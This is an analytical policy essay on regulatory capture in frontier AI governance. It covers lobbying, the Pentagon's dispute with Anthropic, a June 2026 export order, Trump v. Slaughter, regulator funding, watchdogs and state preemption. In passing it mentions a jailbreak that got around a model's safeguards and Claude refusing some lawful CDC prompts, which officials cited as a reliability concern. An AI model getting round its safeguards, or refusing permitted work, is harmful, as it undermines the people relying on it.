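
Access matters most to people who want to stop a law, because 41 senators are usually enough to block one. After the election, Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, reminded opponents of this and advised anyone serious about regulation to build a broad coalition. His colleague Josh Vlasto says the network supports a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Passing such a framework would also require a broad coalition, so neither statement shows whether the network would accept a framework that cost its backers money.

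The political scientist Pepper Culpepper has argued that business tends to get its way most on issues that voters ignore. Voters are paying more attention to AI. In one large poll earlier in 2026, it ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance but had risen faster than any other. By election day, two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good.

### A veto and a draft bill

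Governor Newsom's veto of S.B. 1047 in September 2024 is the case people most often describe as capture. The companies' influence on the bill's text is easy to trace. In July 2024 Anthropic sent legislators the changes it wanted. In August legislators dropped a planned new state agency and most of the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had happened. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz still opposed it.

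Newsom said he vetoed the bill mainly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security, and because it applied strict standards even to basic uses of those models. The first objection was fair, as o1-mini shows. But SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, has the same computing threshold, so narrow coverage probably didn't decide the matter. The second objection fits his later choice better, because SB 53 has much lighter requirements for the models it covers.

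The industry clearly meant to defeat S.B. 1047, and the outcome suited most of it. It is unclear whether the case meets the rest of Carpenter and Moss's test. Critics of the bill included academics and members of Congress, some of whom sincerely thought it would damage research. Newsom governs a state whose budget depends on technology companies, so he would have had reason to worry about driving them away even without lobbying. Records of his office's meetings, or earlier drafts of his veto message, might show whether the companies changed his mind or he already agreed with them.

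AI companies can also try to influence laws while they are being drafted. Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal bill in Congress before the press published it in October 2026. The bill was much weaker than the framework Anthropic had published in June, and it would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the clause on state laws was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

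Part of the gap between the two documents may be ordinary compromise. A bill needs Republican votes and President Trump's signature, and a company that wants some law soon might ask for less than it would like. Alternatively, Anthropic may support strong rules in public but prefer weaker ones when legislators are drafting. If the company had published the draft itself and listed the stronger provisions it would still accept, it would be easier to choose between these explanations. Congress has not adopted the text, so it is too early to call this capture. If it does, the FRONTIER Act's July text will be a public baseline for measuring what the industry gained.

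### Rules that only large companies can afford

Most of Wei's experts worried about weak rules or none. Stigler originally worried about the opposite, that established companies would welcome strict rules to keep others out. Suppose complying with a law costs $10 million a year whatever the size of the firm. That is 0.05% of revenue for a developer earning $20 billion, and 10% for one earning $100 million. The large firm might support the law even if its only benefit were this advantage over smaller competitors.

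Regulation can favour big companies without any of them asking for it. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut the number of outside technology suppliers they used for European visitors by about 15% in the week after the GDPR took effect. The websites mostly kept the biggest suppliers, and Google's share grew. Google had not written the law to achieve this, so it would not be capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition. The same would apply to Representative Jayapal's charters. The industry did not propose them, but they exempt no AI company and could easily protect the largest firms.

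Current frontier AI laws mostly avoid creating barriers to entry by exempting small firms. One of Wei's experts thought such barriers were irrelevant when a single training run can cost a billion dollars. Another thought companies had no interest in them because the industry had not yet worked out how to make money from AI. That view was reasonable in early 2024, but OpenAI and Anthropic now have large revenues to protect.

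A former congressional staffer said that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, because this costs them nothing and forces competitors to catch up. California's SB 53 partly fits this pattern, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published safety frameworks before the state required them. But the law also added penalties for breaking those frameworks, and a company that only wanted to burden its rivals would have no reason to welcome them.

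Supporters and opponents of strict rules in the AI industry accuse each other of regulatory capture. Citation Needed, which tracks campaign money, notes that critics think Anthropic's policies would help its business. Andreessen Horowitz has made similar accusations against supporters of strict rules, but it invests in start-ups and would gain from having no rules. Because of such interests, Wei and colleagues doubt that some of these complaints are sincere.

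A company's interest is hardest to separate from the public's on rules about open-weight models. OpenAI and Anthropic make money by selling access to models on their own servers, so a strict limit on releasing weights would cost them little and would hurt rivals that give models away. But the limit would also be one of the better-founded safety rules, because nobody can recall weights once they are released. If either company lobbied for it, the safety argument would be sound even though the company's motive would be suspect.

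## How can a regulator be protected from companies and politicians?

Companies influence a regulator through lobbying, job offers and control of the information it needs. Politicians have more direct means, because they choose its head, set its budget and can sometimes order it to act. Some protections against one group leave the regulator more exposed to the other. For example, funding an agency through company fees makes it less dependent on Congress but more dependent on the companies. In 2026 the US government twice used broad legal powers against the AI developer Anthropic. These disputes are the best evidence so far of how politicians might use power over AI.

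### The Pentagon and Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) dates the start of the dispute to autumn 2025, when the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop them. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

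Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

The government's main concern was reliability. Military commanders need to know that software will not refuse a lawful task during an operation, and Claude had already refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In court, Justice Department lawyers described AI models as "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026), and the case came to depend on whether the Pentagon could trust Anthropic. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that a supplier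 of critical software creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The government's only rationale was a four-page memo, which officials wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. The government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could secretly access Claude once the military had installed it. Hegseth had proposed treating the company as essential days before he called it a danger, and his department kept negotiating with it afterwards. Lin accepted that the department could choose another supplier, but not that it could organise a boycott.

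On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second label, which Hegseth had issued under a different law. Both rulings can stand, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), because the law before Lin concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the other law covers "any person" who might manipulate one. The appeals court therefore did not require bad intent. It treated the refusals at the CDC as a reasonable ground for concern, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), although Lin had seen nothing sinister in them. The majority also held that Hegseth had acted because the contract talks failed, not because Anthropic had spoken out.

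Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that the same reasoning might apply to a logistics firm that refuses to send staff into a war zone without protection. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. For now, the department may keep Anthropic out of its own contracts, but Lin's order prevents the wider boycott.

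The same officials acted on the same facts under both laws. Lin's ruling rested partly on the narrower definition, and the broader one helped the officials win in Washington. Legislators who give an AI regulator emergency powers should therefore assume that some future official will interpret any broad wording as widely as possible.

### The June order

Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to block every foreign national from using them, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

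The order followed a report of a jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive had reportedly told the Treasury Secretary about one that worked on Fable 5 (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Officials had good reason to worry about a model with strong hacking skills if strangers could bypass its safeguards, and Anthropic's chief executive had refused to withdraw the models voluntarily. Anthropic said that the jailbreak was narrow and that applying the same standard across the industry would halt nearly all new releases. It agreed that government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set by statute.

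Just Security pointed out that the government published neither the order nor its legal basis. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. A Harvard Law Review essay notes that the department cited a rule about military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, yet applied the order to foreigners from every country. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, by a supporter of AI oversight, objects that the administration had chosen a voluntary review scheme ten days earlier and then used the least accountable tool it had.

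White House officials at first demanded a guarantee that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, which security experts said might be impossible. The department lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic blocked the particular jailbreak, so the pressure may have made the model somewhat safer. But the company had to negotiate in private with no published standard to meet, and the Commerce Secretary reserved the right to reconsider.

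Anthropic was not the only company affected. Later that month OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to customers the White House had vetted, simply because officials asked. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser then on his way to OpenAI, said the government's requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself". When requirements are secret, officials can favour a friend or punish a critic without anyone being able to prove it, and even a careful company cannot prepare to meet them. War on the Rocks published a proposal for a statutory agency to review the security of AI models, partly so that such decisions would depend less on personalities.

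### What Trump v. Slaughter changed

For most of the past century, Congress protected some American regulators from presidents by creating independent commissions. The president appointed the members for fixed terms but could remove them only for a reason such as neglect of duty. In 2023 Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed an independent body to license AI, and industry leaders endorsed the idea in testimony to Congress.

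In March 2025 President Trump fired two members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his priorities. On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that he could. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, and that officials use that power when they write binding rules, decide cases and sue companies. It argued that voters cannot hold the president responsible for what these officials do unless he can remove them. It added that agencies free of the president often end up more dependent on Congress. The dissenting justices replied that the Constitution does not specifically address removal and that independent agencies date back to 1887.

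The decision surprised few lawyers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the Court had already let Trump dismiss members of several other bodies through its emergency docket. On the day of the decision, the justices made an exception for the Federal Reserve because of its distinct history, but a new AI agency could hardly claim that history. A federal commission with power to block a model would almost certainly be using executive power, so the president could fire its members at will. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says the Court left open how far the ruling applies to officials below an agency's leadership, including whether Congress can still protect civil servants from being fired. That matters for an AI agency because its engineers may have to report unwelcome test results.

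Congress can still require the Senate to confirm a commission's members. It can also require a quorum, the minimum number of members for a valid decision, or a supermajority vote. If a five-member commission needs four votes to block a model and the president's party holds three seats, the president's allies could not use that power to punish a company without persuading at least one member from outside the party.

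These rules are much better at preventing a bad order than at making an agency act. A president who wants the commission to do nothing can fire two members and leave their seats empty. The National Labor Relations Board had too few members to decide cases for most of 2025 after Trump fired one of them. If the law required approval before release, an AI commission without a quorum could not approve any model. If the law instead let models through when a deadline passed, every model would be released without review. A law that requires a quorum should therefore specify who takes over reviews when the commission lacks one.

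Wilf-Townsend thinks the ruling strengthens the case for licensed private auditors. No official can dismiss an auditor's director overnight, and a law could require a formal process before the government ends a licence. Auditors could also give the public a second opinion when the government says a model is too dangerous to release. But he warns that the courts may limit how much public power Congress can give private bodies, and that a badly designed auditing system could be worse than a well-run agency.

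### Money

Most agencies depend on yearly appropriations, so legislators can weaken a law without repealing it by refusing to pay for its enforcement. Prabhakar and colleagues make the broader point that budgets decide whether a government can carry out its commitments at all. The main public bodies for frontier AI are small, and only the European one can fine a developer under an AI law:

| Body | Money | Staff | Power over developers |
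|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (United States) | Up to $10 million from Congress for the 2026 fiscal year | A few dozen in 2025 | Tests models by agreement |
| AI Security Institute (Britain) | About £66 million a year | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | Tests models by agreement |
| AI Office (European Union) | About €46 million to start up in 2024 | More than 125 in 2025, including people who promote AI in industry | Can demand information and, since August 2026, impose fines |

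Leading the Future, one of the AI industry's political networks, spent more than five times CAISI's yearly allocation on the 2026 elections.

A levy makes the regulated companies pay for the regulator, so legislators do not have to approve its funding each year. New York's RAISE Act imposes one on large developers. Fees helped make the FDA faster, but they also gave the Office of Thrift Supervision a reason to please the banks that paid it. An AI levy would work better if developers could not escape it by changing regulator, and if a formula in the statute set each company's share so that the agency could not bargain over it.

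If five developers had combined yearly revenue of $100 billion, a levy of 0.1% would raise $100 million, ten times CAISI's allocation. But if one of them earned 40% of the revenue, an order that shut down its only product for a year could cost the agency up to $40 million. Legislators could cushion the loss by basing the levy on average revenue over three years, letting the agency keep a reserve, and collecting from a wider group of companies. For example, the public board that inspects American auditors gets most of its money from the companies being audited rather than from the auditing firms.

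A levy offers little protection against a president who controls the agency's head. In 2010 Congress had the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draw its money from the Federal Reserve, outside the yearly budget, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 2024. In February 2025 Russell Vought, the bureau's acting director, asked for no new money for the next quarter. That summer Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by nearly half. A statute could prevent a director from declining the money by making the transfer automatic, but a later Congress could change the statute.

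### Pay and jobs in industry

The ordinary US federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year, and leading AI developers pay experienced researchers several times that. In 1989, after the savings and loan crisis, Congress let the main bank regulators set their own pay, and it did the same for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in 2002. Britain's AI Security Institute has offered technical staff up to about £145,000, far above normal civil service rates. It has hired senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which shows that higher pay and interesting work together can attract them.

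Pay increases for promotion matter as well as the overall level of pay. The economist Joseph Kalmenovitz found that SEC staff with more to gain from promotion were more active in enforcement. An engineer who can earn a large raise inside an agency has less reason to impress a future employer outside it.

Limits on regulators taking industry jobs are popular, but they can go wrong. Kalmenovitz and two colleagues studied a rule that restricts US officials' next jobs once their salary passes a threshold. They estimated that, at agencies with broad powers over high-paying industries, about a third of regulators gave up around 5% of their possible pay to stay below the threshold and avoid the restrictions. Those officials also issued fewer and less costly rules. This is some of the best evidence that the prospect of an industry job affects regulators before they leave.

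But Ed deHaan and colleagues found that SEC lawyers who later joined firms that defend companies against the agency had, on average, won tougher outcomes while in government, perhaps because winning big cases advertises their skill. A complete ban on such moves would deprive the agency of these lawyers.

American law bars some senior bank examiners from working for a bank they oversaw until a year after they leave the regulator. The rule is mild because they can still work for thousands of other banks. With only about five frontier developers, an AI examiner may have overseen all of them, so the same rule would shut them out of the frontier industry for a year. Someone who could earn $600,000 there would lose a lot of money. The government could pay former examiners their old salary during the ban. This would cost less than $200,000 each, which is small compared with the harm from an examiner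 going easy on a future employer. Limits on people moving from companies to the regulator are simpler, because a new recruit can sell any shares and stay out of decisions about a former employer.

### Published reasons and court review

Agencies can publish the reasons for their decisions and a list of their meetings with companies. The European Commission already registers senior officials' meetings, so researchers could count the industry's share of them. Publishing the reasons for decisions also makes it harder for companies to hide or misstate them. In 2015 researchers at the FDA compared 61 letters in which it had declined to approve a drug with what the companies had announced. About a fifth of the companies announced nothing, and another fifth gave none of the FDA's reasons in their announcements.

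Some reasons for blocking an AI model will be secret, because describing the weakness might help attackers. The agency could still publish the legal test, its conclusion and what the company must do, and send the technical evidence in confidence to a court and congressional committees. In June the government could have said that a jailbreak had prompted the order without explaining how the jailbreak worked.

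Courts can force an agency to give reasons, but they are slow compared with AI releases. Anthropic sued over the supply chain label on 9 March. Lin temporarily blocked the label early in the case, but her final ruling came more than five months after Anthropic sued. The department withdrew the June order after 18 days, before any court had settled whether it was lawful. Judges also defer to the government in wartime. In April the Washington appeals court refused to suspend the label, contrasting a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company with judges managing military technology during a war. An AI statute could require a hearing before an independent judge within days of any emergency order, and limit how long the order lasts without the judge's approval.

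A regulator can also abuse its power without issuing an order. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group claimed that the head of New York's Department of Financial Services had pressed insurers to drop it because of its views. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that such coercion would violate the group's right to free speech. The same department will house New York's new AI office. A future head who disliked a chatbot's political answers could hint that its developer's safety framework needed a closer look, and the company might change the answers to avoid trouble. Equal treatment rules and public records of meetings make this kind of pressure easier to detect, but hints made by phone would still be hard to trace.

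### Private rights to sue

If a law lets private people sue, it can be enforced even when the agency responsible is passive. Under the False Claims Act, someone who knows of fraud against the US government can sue on its behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. These whistleblower suits brought in about $2.4 billion of the $2.9 billion the government recovered under the Act in the 2024 fiscal year.

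Private suits can also burden companies that have done little harm. California's Proposition 65 requires warnings about certain chemicals and lets anyone sue over a missing warning. Much of the settlement money goes to lawyers' fees, and many businesses add unnecessary warnings to avoid being sued.

Federal courts limit these rights. A person must normally have suffered a concrete injury to sue, which excludes most people worried about a disaster that has not happened. In 2024 a federal judge in Florida also ruled that whistleblower suits under the False Claims Act are unconstitutional, because enforcing federal law belongs to the executive branch. That reasoning is similar to the reasoning in *Slaughter*. If higher courts adopted it, Congress would have fewer ways to get a law enforced under a president who did not want to enforce it.

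### Automatic triggers

An automatic trigger removes the decision that companies and politicians would try to influence. In 1991, after the savings and loan crisis, Congress required supervisors to act when a bank's capital falls below fixed levels. They must first restrict the bank's growth and payments to owners, and eventually close it. The law made it harder for supervisors to ignore a bank's problems, but the Government Accountability Office found that it did not prevent heavy losses after 2007. Capital tends to fall only after a bank is already in trouble.

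Mehta proposes a more flexible approach for AI, which he calls guided discretion. A public index would track how fast the leading developers' systems had become more capable over recent weeks or months, rather than the years that bank rules cover. If the index rose quickly, the regulator would have to respond publicly, but it would make the final decision on how far to tighten the rules. A dangerous test result could trigger tighter controls at once. An official who wanted to spare a favoured company would have to explain why the index did not apply to it.

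Officials can also rewrite a trigger. According to Mehta, US financial authorities tightened their rules for designating firms as systemically important in 2023, and a 2026 proposal would partly reverse this. Triggers based on plain events are more reliable than those based on capability scores. For example, a law could require an inquiry within ten days of a developer learning that its agents have entered someone else's computers.

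### A watchdog with the regulator's file

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite, who developed the theory of responsive regulation in a 1992 book, worried that companies may capture an agency that cooperates closely with them. They proposed tripartism, which would give public-interest groups the same information and right to sue as the regulator, and a seat in its negotiations with companies.

A game with invented numbers shows how this works. A firm can take a safety measure that costs $20 million or skip it. If the firm skips it, the agency can impose an $80 million penalty or look away. Looking away is easier for the agency's leaders, because imposing the penalty brings them one point of political trouble. But if they look away, a watchdog group can sue, which leads to the same penalty for the firm and five points of embarrassment for the agency. The group gains two points, after its costs, from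 winning a good case.

| What happens | Firm | Agency | Watchdog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm takes the measure | –$20 million | 0 | 0 |
| Firm skips it and the agency penalises it | –$80 million | –1 | 0 |
| Firm skips it, the agency looks away and nobody sues | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Firm skips it, the agency looks away and the watchdog sues | –$80 million | –5 | +2 |

Without a watchdog, the agency lets the firm skip the measure because it loses nothing by doing so, and the firm saves $20 million. With a watchdog, the agency knows that the group would sue if it did nothing, so it would penalize the firm and lose one point rather than be sued and lose five. The firm expects the penalty and takes the measure, so the group doesn't have to sue.

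The result depends on how often the watchdog finds violations that the agency ignores. The agency will act as long as the chance of exposure is above one in five. Below that, the expected embarrassment is less than one point, and the agency ignores violations again. The firm then faces at most a 20% chance of an $80 million penalty, an expected $16 million, which is less than the cost of the safety measure. The watchdog's access to the regulator's file is therefore very important. California now has part of this arrangement. The Midas Project could spot OpenAI's missing risk ratings because the framework was public, but it cannot see confidential incident reports, and only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53.

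The watchdog must also lose something when it brings a bad case. A group that opposes AI and values any delay may sue careful firms as readily as careless ones. If each suit costs a firm $15 million, a careful firm that spends $20 million on the safety measure ends up paying $35 million, and its harmless product arrives late. Courts could make a group pay the other side's costs when its case is frivolous, but too harsh a rule would deter groups with good cases.

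Companies may also capture the watchdog. Ayres and Braithwaite propose letting rival groups compete for the role, so that a group that becomes too lenient can be replaced. This is harder in AI, because few groups have the expertise and some have backers with conflicts of interest. Public First, for instance, campaigns for stricter rules, but its largest backer is Anthropic. Sharing the file with these groups is also a security risk, because it may contain trade secrets or instructions that would help someone build a weapon. The government could give security clearances to a few people in each group, but officials could then exclude a critic by refusing clearance.

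Critics also ask why an unelected group should have a public power. The best reply is that the group could only make the agency apply a law that elected legislators wrote. It could not change the law or settle a case for everyone else.

Many US states have an official consumer advocate who can see electric utilities' data and argue against price increases. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller found that regulators allowed utilities lower returns in states with such an advocate. This is limited evidence for AI regulation, because states that create advocates may differ in other ways and low prices are easier to measure than safety. For frontier AI, a legislature could begin with one publicly funded advocate who can see the regulator's full file, demand a written decision by a deadline and go to court if none comes.

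### Four kinds of regulator compared

| Design | Pressure from companies | Pressure from politicians | Democratic accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal commission | Fair resistance, since companies must persuade several members | Weak since *Slaughter*; voting rules can stop an abusive order but not neglect | Good: the Senate confirms members, who can vote in public |
| Office inside a department | Weak, since companies can appeal to the secretary or the White House | Weakest, because one official can overrule the staff | Clearest, because voters know the president is responsible |
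| State agency | Mixed, since the state may fear losing jobs and tax revenue | The president cannot fire its head, but a governor may and Congress can override state law | Good for the state's voters, poor for everyone else |
| Licensed auditors | Weak if companies choose and pay them; much better with random assignment | Strongest, although officials control the licences | Weakest, because no voter can remove them |

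The ratings are judgements and depend on how each body is set up. A department office funded by a levy, with its own pay scale and a duty to publish its test results, could resist pressure better than a commission with none of these.

The designs differ in how much they could have limited the June order. The Commerce Secretary could have overruled an office in his own department. A commission that needed four votes out of five could not have issued the order without the vote of at least one member from outside the president's party, and firing those members would have left it with too few votes. A state agency might have reached its own view of the jailbreak, but neither it nor licensed auditors could have lifted a federal export order. Auditors who already had access to Fable 5 could, however, have told the public within days whether the jailbreak was as narrow as Anthropic said.

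## Should states, national governments or an international body hold the power?

Having several regulators can protect a country if one is captured by the industry it regulates, but only if companies must satisfy all of them rather than choose one. Banks could once choose a lenient supervisor, but an AI developer that does business in both California and Texas must meet the stricter state's law, wherever its offices are.

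Suppose that three regulators each run the check from the earlier invented example, which catches 60% of dangerous models and wrongly blocks 1% of safe ones, and that they make their mistakes independently:

| Arrangement | Dangerous models caught | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One regulator | 60% | 1% |
| Three regulators, and all must approve | 94% | 3% |
| Three regulators, and the developer needs only one approval | 22% | Almost none |

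Several regulators are also harder for companies to capture than one. If a company has an independent 30% chance of capturing each of three regulators, it has less than a 3% chance of capturing all three. But regulators that copy each other's tests share the same blind spots, so the second and third add paperwork but little safety. Having several regulators is worthwhile mainly when they use different methods.

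### The American fight over state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by a single vote, a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. According to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, the Senate version tied the ban to federal funding. States that complied could share $500 million in new broadband grants, but a state that took the money and then broke the terms could lose its part of a $42.5 billion fund. This put the most pressure on poor, rural states. Montana's share of the larger fund equalled 22% of its state budget, compared with 0.3% for New York.

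In 2025 Congress considered a ban on state AI regulation that would have put no national rules in its place. Congress has often replaced state laws with national ones, as it did for food labels in 1990 and trucking in 1994, but it had almost never overridden them without a replacement. Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected to the ban, as did many Republican governors. A late change cut it to five years, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

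President Trump then tried to do the same thing without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he ordered the attorney general to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can't block states" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). DeSantis was right about the law, but pressure can work without legal force. In February the White House wrote to the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a disclosure bill by a Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia later beat a sitting state senator in a primary with almost 70% of the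 vote.

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued but before any court ruled. The lawsuits' influence is hard to judge because Colorado's governor had wanted changes since he signed the original.

The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026 would have overridden, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. In return, it offered the states' defenders national rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains that the expiry date was meant to force Congress to revisit the subject. State attorneys general could also have enforced the federal rules, in case federal officials did not.

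Charlie Bullock, in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), called the draft the best federal framework so far but thought it would do more harm than good. He worried about how many state laws it would override. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law may do. By the same reasoning, the draft might override a state rule to protect children from chatbots if companies could obey it only by retraining their models. It would almost certainly override a Texas ban on developing AI intended to produce child sexual abuse material.

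In the same month, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the three-year freeze. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said at a debate that Keith (2026) describes in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. At the pace METR measured in November, the length of task that models can complete would double ten times in three years.

Later proposals would mostly take less power from the states. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would bar new state duties in only three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, states would keep their rules on how people use AI, their protections for minors and their general laws. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the bill, asked that state laws stay in force until the federal replacements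 are ready (Capitol Releases). Officials would have 180 days to write the minimum standard for safety frameworks, and licensed verifiers would start later, so if the state duties ended at once, companies could for a while owe the public less than they do now.

Stan reported that in September Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were still negotiating a bill that would override state laws. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), twenty groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, asked the Senate for national rules that would let states set stricter ones. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new FRONTIER Act that would take this approach. As of 1 December, her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes, according to Lau and colleagues.

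### A floor or a ceiling

Suppose a federal law gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, one state gives them 48 hours and another gives them 15 days. If the federal law is a ceiling, the deadline becomes 72 hours everywhere. If it is a floor, the deadline stays at 48 hours in the first state and falls to 72 hours in the second. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft of March 2026 would instead override state laws only where they conflict with the federal one, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. The 48-hour rule would probably survive, since a company can obey both laws by reporting early, but a court would make the final decision.

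A federal minimum standard is easy to apply to deadlines, but harder to apply when one state wants fast, brief reports and the federal government wants slower, detailed ones. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would decide which law is "more protective". The Clean Air Act handles this for cars by letting only California seek federal permission for stricter emission standards. Other states may copy either California or the federal government, so manufacturers face two sets of rules instead of fifty. This arrangement depends on continued federal support, and in 2025 Congress revoked the permission for California's electric car rules.

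Supporters of a ceiling point to the number of state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. More than 1,500 were under consideration in 2026, according to Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026). Matt Schruers, who runs the CCIA, says some online safety laws require companies to check users' ages while limiting the personal data they may keep for the check. Small firms may leave a state when compliance gets too difficult. The CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would bring the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Of this, $561 billion is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, a figure that rests on the group's own assumptions (Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026)).

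Most of those bills cover deepfakes, hiring, chatbots for children and other subjects unrelated to frontier models. As Bullock points out, California, New York and Illinois have nearly identical transparency rules for frontier developers, so a company with billions in revenue can comply with all three at little extra cost. The argument against a patchwork of state laws is therefore strongest for small firms that use AI, but the July text would override only laws about frontier models.

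A better argument for federal power, from Bullock, is that states lack the capacity to regulate frontier developers well. Illinois will require audits, but its law doesn't explicitly let any agency write detailed rules for them, and companies will choose and pay their auditors. xAI complies with California's law by publishing a safety framework that describes its precautions in general terms, and the state has no realistic way to demand more. Some of the dangers are also national security matters. Federal expertise takes years to build, so Bullock wants Congress to start now.

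That is a reason to have a strong federal regulator, but it doesn't require weakening the states. States have passed laws while Congress has not, and their experiments have been informative. CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed, while more moderate ones, which resembled what companies already did, became law. A federal ceiling on state laws would freeze the rules of 2026 while the models keep changing.

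A federal minimum standard also has a drawback, because it doesn't stop a state from being too strict. A large state could require approval before release and set no deadline for its officials to decide. A company might then hold a model back everywhere, since a separate version for one state is expensive. Congress could reduce this risk by letting states add to the rules on disclosure, audits and reporting, where stricter rules cause little delay, but letting only one national body block a model. The national body might abuse that power, as the June order against Anthropic suggests, so state attorneys general would still need access to the evidence.

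### How far one government's rules reach

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggested that state laws on frontier AI might become national standards in practice. The legal scholar Anu Bradford had described something similar for Europe, which she called the Brussels effect. When a market is too big to abandon and making one product is cheaper than making two, a company follows the strictest rules everywhere it sells.

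AI fits this description only partly. Few developers would train one frontier model for Europe and another for everyone else, but it is easier to sell access in some places and not others. Google kept its chatbot Bard out of the European Union until July 2023, months after its American release, while it dealt with questions from a privacy regulator. In 2024 Meta withheld a new model from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. A strict rule can therefore lead a developer to improve its product everywhere or to withhold it from the people the rule was meant to protect.

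California has a different kind of influence, because several leading developers have their headquarters there and its law covers even the models they keep in-house. People in any country can read the safety frameworks that the law requires companies to publish. Other legislators also copy the law. Bullock notes that parts of the June federal draft repeated California's transparency rules almost word for word.

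The AI rules that different governments share are mostly ones industry had already accepted, so the overlap is not good evidence that the strictest governments set the rules for everyone else. CSIS found that American state laws, the EU's code and international commitments all ask for much the same things: a safety framework, some publication of it, a risk assessment and steps to reduce the risk. But 20 leading companies had already promised to write safety frameworks at a summit in Seoul in 2024. American state bills have not followed the EU in covering a wider range of harms. Meta refused to sign the EU's code in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

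### China and Britain

China already has something close to pre-release approval. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has to register it and pass a security assessment. By the end of 2024, 302 services had registered. Officials care a great deal about political content. The rules exempt research and models that a company does not offer to the public, so a Chinese developer could train a very dangerous model without triggering them. A central authority can act quickly, though a company that disagrees has few places to appeal. During the national college entrance exams in June 2025, Chinese AI companies switched off image recognition in their chatbots so that students could not use it to cheat.

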